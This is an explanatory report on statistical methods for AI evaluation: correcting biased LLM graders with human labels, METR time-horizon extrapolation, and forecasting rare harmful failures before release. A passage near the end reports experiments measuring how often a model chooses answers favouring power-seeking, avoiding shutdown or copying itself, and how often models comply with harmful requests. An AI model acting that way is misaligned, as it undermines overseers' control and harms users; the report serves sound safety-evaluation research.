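Suppose a grader passes 70% of 10,000 answers. People label a random 200 of them and pass 64%, while the grader passes 72% of the same 200. The grader wrongly passes 10% of the sample and wrongly fails 2%, so its score there is 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 points from 70% gives a corrected score of 62% for all the answers. *The RAT* (2026) describes a real grader with a similar bias, which recognised most good answers but also passed many bad ones.

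The corrected score is also more precise than the human labels alone. The human grade minus the automated grade is −1 for 10% of the labelled answers, +1 for 2% and 0 for the other 88%. The variance of these differences is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136. Dividing by 200, adding the small sampling variance of the 10,000 automated grades and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 2.4 points. The human labels alone give 64% with a standard error of 3.4 points, and people would have to label about 390 answers, almost 200 more, to bring that down to 2.4.

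The method makes no assumptions about how the grader works, so its users don't need to know why the grader makes mistakes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an invented example in which a student compares two prompts for a system that writes feedback. One prompt tells the system to write plainly, which makes the feedback shorter, and the grader gives longer feedback higher scores. The student labels 15 items from each version without knowing which version each came from. The correction can then account for the bias even if the student never notices that length is the cause.

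The basic formula can make the estimate worse if the grader is too inaccurate. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the grader wrongly passes 6% of its answers and wrongly fails another 6%. Agreement is 88%, as before, but with 200 labels the corrected score has a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 2.1 for the human labels alone. A refined version avoids this by giving the grader a weight, λ:

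corrected score = mean human grade on the labelled answers + λ × (mean automated grade on the other answers − mean automated grade on the labelled answers)

With a weight of 0, the grader has no effect, and a weight of 1 gives essentially the basic formula. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone, but developers have to estimate that weight from the data. In the first example the best weight is about 0.8, which reduces the standard error only from 2.4 to 2.3 points.

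Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested this version on six translation datasets with human scores for every item. They repeatedly hid most of the human scores and tried to recover the difference between two translation systems. With one language model as the grader, 95% confidence intervals based only on its scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human labels alone. But in simulations with few labels, the standard significance test too often found differences that did not exist, so Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which is more reliable for small samples.

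### Why a weak grader saves at most half the labels

How many labels a grader can save depends on the correlation ρ between its grades and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that a grader can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

No unbiased method can do better with pass-or-fail grades and a random sample of human labels, unless it models how the grades depend on the question. Adding more automated grades does not change this limit, because the remaining error comes from the small sample used to measure the grader's bias.

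Their main theorem assumes that the grader agrees with people on at least half of the answers, and that this agreement rate is no higher than the accuracy of the model being graded. Then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the grader can at most double the effective number of labels, which means it can save at most half of them.

To see why, take 100 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time. Ten are wrong, and a grader that is also 90% accurate makes 10 mistakes. The best it can do is fail all 10 wrong answers along with 10 right ones, so half the answers it fails are right. Then ρ² is 0.44 and each human label is worth 1.8. If the grader instead misses 5 wrong answers and fails 5 right ones, ρ² is 0.20 and each label is worth about 1.25. Dorner and colleagues prove the result formally by writing ρ² in terms of the model's score, the agreement rate and the share of wrong answers the grader catches,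 then checking every point where ρ² could reach a maximum.

The theorem doesn't cover the example with 10,000 answers, because the grader is wrong on 12% of the answers and the model on 36%. Even so, the grader could make the human labels in that example worth at most 2.2 times as many. Dorner and colleagues also give a more general limit for graders that make fewer mistakes than the model. If the grader makes half as many, the limit is a factor of four.

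In the experiments, the gains were usually smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, pass-or-fail grades more than doubled the effective number of labels only when the best models of 2024 graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's grades came close to doubling that number for some models but never did. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects and correcting each one separately did not help much. When GPT-4 graded the stronger Claude, the gain was less than twofold in every subject.

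Finer grades increased the gain a little for every model tested. Instead of marking each answer right or wrong, the researchers used the probability that the grader, Llama 3.1 405B, gave to the answer the evaluated model had chosen. The gain slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the grader, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which is stronger than the grader. Dorner and colleagues prove that a version of the limit also applies to prediction-powered inference with grades of this kind.

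### Graders facing stronger models

Stronger models also make mistakes that are harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had each of 15 models grade solutions by 15 models. Graders recognised correct solutions well whoever wrote them, but caught far fewer of the wrong ones when a strong model had written them. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot. A strong model may make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it to a wrong answer.

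Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that graders are less reliable on questions they cannot answer themselves. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) similarly suggests that graders judge other models' responses more accurately when they have answered the question correctly themselves. High overall agreement with human labels can hide this problem if most of the questions are easy for the grader.

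A reference answer can solve much of this problem, because comparing two answers is easier than working one out. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people more often than GPT-4o did when Qwen was given better reference answers than the machine-written ones given to GPT-4o. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, argue that matching free-form answers to a reference is now good enough to replace multiple-choice tests. With good references, a grader can be more accurate than the model it grades, so the factor-of-two limit no longer applies. Someone still has to write a correct reference for each question, but it can be reused for every model tested.

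The grader also has to score answers against the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that graders often relied on what they had already learned instead of the reference. The test was artificial, but a grader could make the same mistake whenever a correct reference contradicts something it has learned.

Developers may hardly need a model as grader when a program can check the answer. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses a program to compare mathematical answers with the reference symbolically, and a model grades only those whose reference is a description in words. For one set of search questions, a model grades only the answers that failed an exact match, since they may be right but worded differently. Developers then need human labels mainly to check the cases that the program could not settle.

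### Labels from easier or older cases

The correction is reliable only if the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers it is applied to. Developers are often tempted to reuse labels from an older model or an easier set of questions because new labels are expensive. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the true score differs between the labelled sample and the target, even if the grader behaves the same way on both.

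They recommend another correction, which uses the grader's two error rates instead of its average error:

corrected score = (share passed − F) / (T − F)

T is the share of right answers that the grader passes, and F is the share of wrong answers that it passes. In the example with 200 labels, people passed 128 answers and the grader passed 124 of these, so T is 96.9%. The grader also passed 20 of the 72 wrong answers, so F is 27.8%. The table shows the average results when a developer uses those labels to correct scores on other answers.

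| Answers to be scored | True score | Grader passes | Prediction-powered inference | Error-rate correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the labelled ones | 64% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Harder, same error rates | 40% | 55.4% | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Harder, and the grader passes half of the wrong answers | 40% | 68.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% |

In the second row, the grader has more wrong answers to pass by mistake, so subtracting 8 points is no longer enough. The error-rate correction allows for this, but it fails in the third row, where the harder answers also change how often the grader passes a wrong answer. *Variation in Verification* suggests that this happens when a grader moves from grading weaker models to grading stronger ones. The confidence intervals would not show the developer the problem, because they are calculated as if the old labels still applied.

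The error-rate correction also needs a fairly accurate grader. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a grader that is equally good on right and wrong answers must be correct at least 85% of the time before this correction beats averaging the same number of human labels. They tested seven graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, which they consider easier to grade, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

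*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured what happens when developers reuse one model's labels for another. It compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, using two graders.

| Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Automated grades alone | −12.7 | −11.5 |
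| Error-rate correction, one model's labels used for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting with shared labels made the error worse, and the true value fell well outside the confidence intervals. Both graders distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen than for Gemma. Mistral Large was only 9 percentage points more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one for Gemma, compared with 38 points for Qwen. Family bias does not explain the result, since Gemma 4 also underrated Gemma 3.

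Separate labels identified the right winner but exaggerated its lead. When a grader is this poor, prediction-powered inference gives it little weight and relies mostly on the labelled sample, so an unlucky sample may partly explain the exaggeration. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's error rates separately for each model before sharing labels. That requires some new labels for every model, so sharing saves less labelling.

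New labels help only if people can grade the answers correctly. Prediction-powered inference estimates the score that human graders would give, including any mistakes they share. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that human graders have their own biases, and that models are starting to surpass people in some specialised fields. In those fields, a person may accept the same persuasive wrong answer as the automated grader, and the corrected score would still count it as right.

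## Estimating performance on long tasks from shorter ones

Developers also want to know whether an AI agent, a model that uses tools and works through many steps on its own, could finish a project that would take a person a month. Few tests of that length exist, and running and grading them is slow. Evaluators therefore give agents tasks that take people minutes or hours, then extrapolate. Some extend a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Others measure the success rate on each stage of a long task and multiply the rates.

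### The time horizon

The best-known curve comes from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current version, which uses 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds. Each task is self-contained, and a program checks whether an attempt passes.

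METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. If METR has no reliable times, it usually relies on an expert's estimate. The length measures the task's difficulty, not how long the AI works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

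Each AI attempts each task several times. METR then fits this curve to its results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are constants for that AI. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p:

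horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, this is h divided by 4^(1/β). The table uses h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, close to METR's values for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% |

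The 80% horizon on this curve is 71 minutes, so an AI with a 12-hour horizon still fails one in five tasks that take a person a little over an hour. The last row is an extrapolation, because METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours.

METR also plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates, and forecasters extrapolate the trend. A news digest, *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026), predicts that models will be able to do month-long tasks sometime between 2027 and 2031. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, probably because horizons have grown faster in recent years. Going from 12 hours to a working month takes almost four doublings, which is about 15 months if horizons double every four months and 27 if they double every seven.

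### Where the tasks run out

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves, but it has few long tasks for models to fail. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or longer.

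The estimates for the best models are therefore very uncertain. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out that METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added that model to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

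The two intervals overlap almost completely, but this exaggerates the doubt about which model is better, because both attempted the same tasks and so share much of the error. The uncertainty matters more when estimating the absolute length of task an AI can handle or judging whether progress has sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but Lee notes that this apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

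### How modelling choices change the estimate

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to about a quarter. It then tested how much other reasonable analysis choices would change the estimates. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 changed the most because its horizon was closest to the upper end of the suite's task lengths.

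| Version of the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published method | 12.0 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Corrected for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5.3 hours |

The second row is surprising because better results on easy tasks lower the 50% horizon. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AIs sometimes fail them. The fit can only account for these failures by making the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls and the 80% horizon almost doubles. A few mistakes on tasks of a minute or two can therefore change the estimate for tasks of a day.

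The drop in the third row comes almost entirely from removing RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks whose descriptions are public. Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on these tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR thinks the results are genuine. The drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter at the upper end.

The correction in the last two rows is for error in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably exaggerated, since some are among the longest only because their error was upward. To correct for this, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This is another extrapolation beyond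 the data, and it is unreliable because doubling the existing error sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%.

Other corrections raise the estimated time horizons instead. METR's usual method leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

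The same analysis found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for instance if METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

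### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They fitted a version of the question-difficulty models that evaluators use to choose benchmark questions, and estimated from the data how difficulty depends on human time.

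Difficulty for AIs rose fairly steadily with the time a task takes a person over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check whether their curve was better, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups. They fitted each method to four groups, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been tested. They compared the predictions on 12 measures, which combined four ways of scoring a probability forecast with three ways of weighting the tasks. Their baseline was a version of METR's method that gives every AI the same β, which they chose because it did better than the published method on 11 of the 12 measures.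 Both of their own models beat this baseline on all 12.

Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same, and for most individual AIs the difference could be due to chance. The result therefore changes estimates of past progress more than estimates for current models.

The test held out task families but not task lengths, so it shows only that the new curve predicts performance on new task families at lengths it was fitted on. A test on held-out lengths would be imprecise because there are so few long tasks.

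Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the steady rise in difficulty should continue for tasks longer than about 30 hours. For the AI in the first table, predicted success on a 300-hour task is 37% if difficulty stays flat between 30 and 300 hours, 13% if it rises at the usual rate, and 4% if it rises twice as fast. All three assumptions fit the existing data equally well. If the rate did change after 30 hours, that would be a change of regime, as in the quantum tests where the score stopped tracking fidelity.

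They also estimated each AI's general ability on these tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than their own improved horizons were. So METR's chart may be a good record of ability, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis makes the broader objection that benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much, so they cannot measure the speed of progress. The time horizon was meant to avoid this problem by using a unit that people understand. The flat stretch suggests it only partly succeeds, since equal steps in an easily understood unit may not be equal steps in ability.

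Time horizons also depend on how well the time a task takes humans predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Human time is a good predictor on METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier METR work that found only a weak relation on video-understanding tasks, and work by other researchers that found the same across a broad range of jobs. In those areas, a time horizon would mean little even if evaluators fitted the curve carefully.

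### Multiplying the success rates of short stages

The other method predicts success on a long task from success rates on its parts. If a project has ten stages and an agent completes each one 95% of the time, the predicted chance of completing them all is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Small errors in the stage rate change the prediction a lot. At 93% per stage it is 48%, and at 97% it is 74%.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose using this calculation to find out what makes long tasks hard. An agent that fails 40% of ten-stage projects may have no special weakness on long work, because ordinary mistakes add up. Only a shortfall beyond that needs another explanation. They call the size of the shortfall the *horizon residual*:

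horizon residual = ln(predicted success / observed success)

If the prediction is 60% and the agent succeeds 20% of the time, the residual is ln 3, or about 1.1. It is zero when the prediction is correct and negative when the agent does better than predicted.

Existing studies suggest that agents often do worse in a continuous run. Peng and colleagues describe ChainSWE, a benchmark of 100 chains of software bugs that an agent has to fix one after another. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. The bugs were the same, so the drop came from what the agents had done before. Of the 663 later bugs that agents failed to fix in their own code, the same agents had fixed 318 when starting from correct code.

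In another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on separate steps in developing a program, but the best score in continuous development was 38%. This comparison is less informative because nobody multiplied the separate scores along the actual sequence of steps, so some of the drop may be the ordinary compounding of failures across steps. Peng and colleagues report that no study they reviewed has carried out their whole procedure.

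A positive residual is also not enough to identify its cause. The agent's earlier mistakes may have damaged the code, or the long record of its work may have distracted it. In one experiment on the second possibility, researchers put more errors into the record while keeping its length and format the same, and the model's later answers became less accurate. That task was artificial, and evidence from real projects is harder to interpret. In a benchmark of very long software projects, none of the 71 runs in which the agent had to compress its record succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compression may have caused the failures, or the agents may have needed it mostly in runs that were already going badly.

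Multiplying the stages' success rates is valid only if every stage is necessary, the stages follow a fixed path, and each stage's success rate applies to the situation the earlier stages leave behind. The calculation fails if the agent can go back and repair a mistake, or if it solves an early stage in a valid way that doesn't fit the prepared starting point of the next. Testing stages separately may also give the agent extra help, such as more total time or a clear statement of each goal.

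Averaging stage success rates across projects can also cause an error. Suppose half of the ten-stage projects have a 100% success rate on every stage, and the other half have 90%. The average stage rate is 95%, which gives a predicted project success rate of 60%. But the easy projects always succeed and the others succeed 35% of the time, so the true rate is 67%. Evaluators have to multiply the stage rates within each project before averaging across projects.

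METR's data show how large such errors can be. The curve in the first table gives 82% success on one-hour tasks. Treating a 12-hour task as 12 one-hour stages would predict 0.82^12, or about 9% success, but the curve gives 50%. One reason is that the AI's failures on one-hour tasks come largely from particular tasks that it can't do, and a 12-hour task does not necessarily contain any of those. METR found this pattern on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, where GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Another reason is that agents can notice and correct mistakes along the way.

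The two methods' predictions differ widely beyond the tested range. For a 120-hour task, METR's curve predicts 20% success for the same AI, while multiplying the success rates of ten 12-hour stages, at 50% each, predicts 0.1%. The curve seems more plausible for tasks like METR's, since multiplication already gives inaccurate predictions for them at 12 hours. For a chain of dependent changes to one program, ChainSWE suggests that even multiplication may be too optimistic, because the success rate falls at later stages.

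### Automatic scores and real work

Both methods rely on unusually tidy tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions, do not depend on earlier conversations or other people, and end in a result that a program can check. Lee notes that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, goals may change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

METR reports that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study. In follow-up work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be badly organised or ignore its project's conventions. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real problems from public software projects. *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* reports that maintainers of such projects rejected half of the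 SWE-bench solutions that had passed the tests.

Test quality also matters. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which an AI judge disagreed with 1.4% of the results from tests written for a benchmark, but with 32.4% of those from tests taken from the original projects. Errors at the higher rate could easily hide the difference between two agents or create a horizon residual where none exists.

Companies have begun to publish agents' success rates on in-house work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed real research tasks at the company without help.

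| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The curve for Claude Opus 4.6 predicts about 70% success on METR's three-hour tasks and 60% on its six-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents did much worse than that in October, although Claude Opus 4.6 dates from February. The October agents' success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% on those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

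In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that the horizons METR's tasks would imply for current models are 33 and 41 times as long.

This comparison probably overstates the gap. Naam inferred the implied horizons from a general index of AI capability rather than measuring them. The comparison also mixes two ways of timing tasks. METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. A job that takes OpenAI's own staff 16 minutes could therefore count as more than two hours on METR's scale. That would still leave a gap of at least three or four times, and messier work probably explains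 some of it.

Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters expected. Growth looks faster at lower success rates. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they complete about a third of the time more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if progress on long tasks has outpaced progress in reliability on short ones. In that case, a forecast of when AI will do month-long tasks depends heavily on the success rate the forecaster has in mind.

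### Building longer tasks before models solve them

The direct remedy is to extend the calibration range with longer tasks. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes the suite as nearly saturated only weeks after METR enlarged it.

Long tasks are expensive to use in evaluations mainly because people have to do them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human completion times for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Some people would fail, so METR would have to pay for more attempts. It is also hard to find work of that length that is self-contained enough for a fair test, since longer projects usually involve colleagues and changing plans.

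Models can improve faster than evaluators can write long tasks. METR and the research group Epoch AI built a set of long tasks called MirrorCode, in which an agent has to recreate an existing program. Models were already solving part of it during its development. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program, a job Epoch AI thought would take an engineer weeks. Recreating a program is also an unusually well-specified job, because the agent can compare its version with the original, so success on it is weak evidence of success on other projects of the same length.

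METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The lengths of the new tasks are estimates. If these are no more accurate than METR's earlier estimates, one in five will be wrong by more than a factor of four.

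The open-ended tasks gave weaker results. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above the bar, up from clearly below it a year earlier, but METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

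## Estimating rare failures from limited testing

AI agents fail on long tasks often enough for evaluators to count the failures, but some other failures are so rare that a developer may not see one before release. A developer can test a model on thousands or perhaps millions of requests, while users will send billions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that wrongly complies with one request in 100 million. A million tests would probably show no such failure, but ten billion user requests would produce about a hundred. The target evaluation would measure the model's behaviour over all those requests, and the proxy is a far smaller set of tests.

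### What zero failures show

A model with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing all of n tests. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests with no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications, provided n is above 30.

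By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. That still allows up to about 10,000 failures in 10 million similar requests. To lower the limit to one failure in 10 million requests, a developer would need 30 million tests without a failure.

The limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be much lower or even zero. Drug safety staff use the same rule for side effects that did not occur in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some of them look more common than they are.

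The rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of the requests users will send, and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of the failures, the limit doubles, to 1 in 500 in this example. Developers can use human labels to measure how many failures the grader misses, but only if the labelled sample contains some failures.

Testing each request once also misses many failures, because a model's answer to the same request varies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around their safety training. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most probable answer, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer.

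The second figure is reliable only if the grader is very accurate, since a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 answers would alone flag 63% of the requests. But the same grader flagged only 18% of requests for another model, Olmo 3 7B, so false alarms probably do not explain most of the 74%.

### Forecasting the riskiest request

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet occurred.

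1. For each of m test requests, estimate the *elicitation probability* p, which is the chance that a random answer to that request shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate S, the share of all requests that would score higher. With 1,000 tests, S is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 2/1,000 for the next.
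4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of requests expected from users.

The last step gives a score, which converts back into a probability:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

One request in n has an elicitation probability above p(n), so p(n) is roughly the highest such probability among n requests. The table shows an invented case in which 1,000 tests give a = −4 and b = −13.

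| Number of requests | Score of the riskiest | Its probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | −1.52 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −0.95 | 7.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.37 | 23% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.20 | 44% |

The same line gives the share of requests whose chance of failure is above a chosen level. In this example, about one request in 1.9 million would fail more than half the time.

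Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n requests once. This is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all the requests, where p is each request's chance of failure. It can be high even if every p is low. For example, 100,000 requests that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three standard distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, ln S is close to a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues had no proof that a model's scores belong to this type. They chose it partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training, reasoning that drawing more requests is like optimising for longer.

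### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They based each forecast on a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared it with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. For forecasts of the chance of at least one failure, they used up to 500,000 others. The simpler baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary requests had more influence on it than the riskiest ones.

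The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a danger level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 tests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses raised the average. Underestimating risk gives developers false confidence. The method underestimated the risk of the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

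To save computation, these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, or of a key word in it. A model can give the same information in many other ways, so this probability is a proxy for the behaviour developers worry about. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each request and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. For the riskiest request, forecasts of the probability that the key word would appear were off by 17 percentage points on average. They were right 75% of the time about whether that probability would exceed 50%.

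Another experiment, without hostile users, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts for the worst instruction were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. The errors rose to 14 points, and 18 for the baseline, when no tested instruction had led the model to prefer the bad answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

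Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model, based on which would find riskier requests on the same budget. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

All these experiments extrapolated by a factor of about 1,000 at most. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion requests would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but in the budget experiment the forecasts were slightly too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further.

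The method also requires good estimates of very small probabilities, which Angell and colleagues obtain with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collect answers from the altered model, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

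### Requests unlike the tests

Jones and colleagues drew the tests and the simulated user requests from the same source. They did not check whether their results hold when users send different kinds of request.

Tests can miss a kind of request because it is rare. In the invented example, suppose one request in 100,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A set of 1,000 tests has a 99% chance of containing no such request, in which case the forecast for a million requests would still be 44%. But a million requests would contain about ten that use the trick.

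Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into three parts. The first is noise from the choice of test requests, which tends to make the forecast too high with the usual settings. The second appears if the tail is curved instead of straight, and can make the forecast too high or too low. The third comes from a rare kind of request that the tests miss, and always makes the forecast too low.

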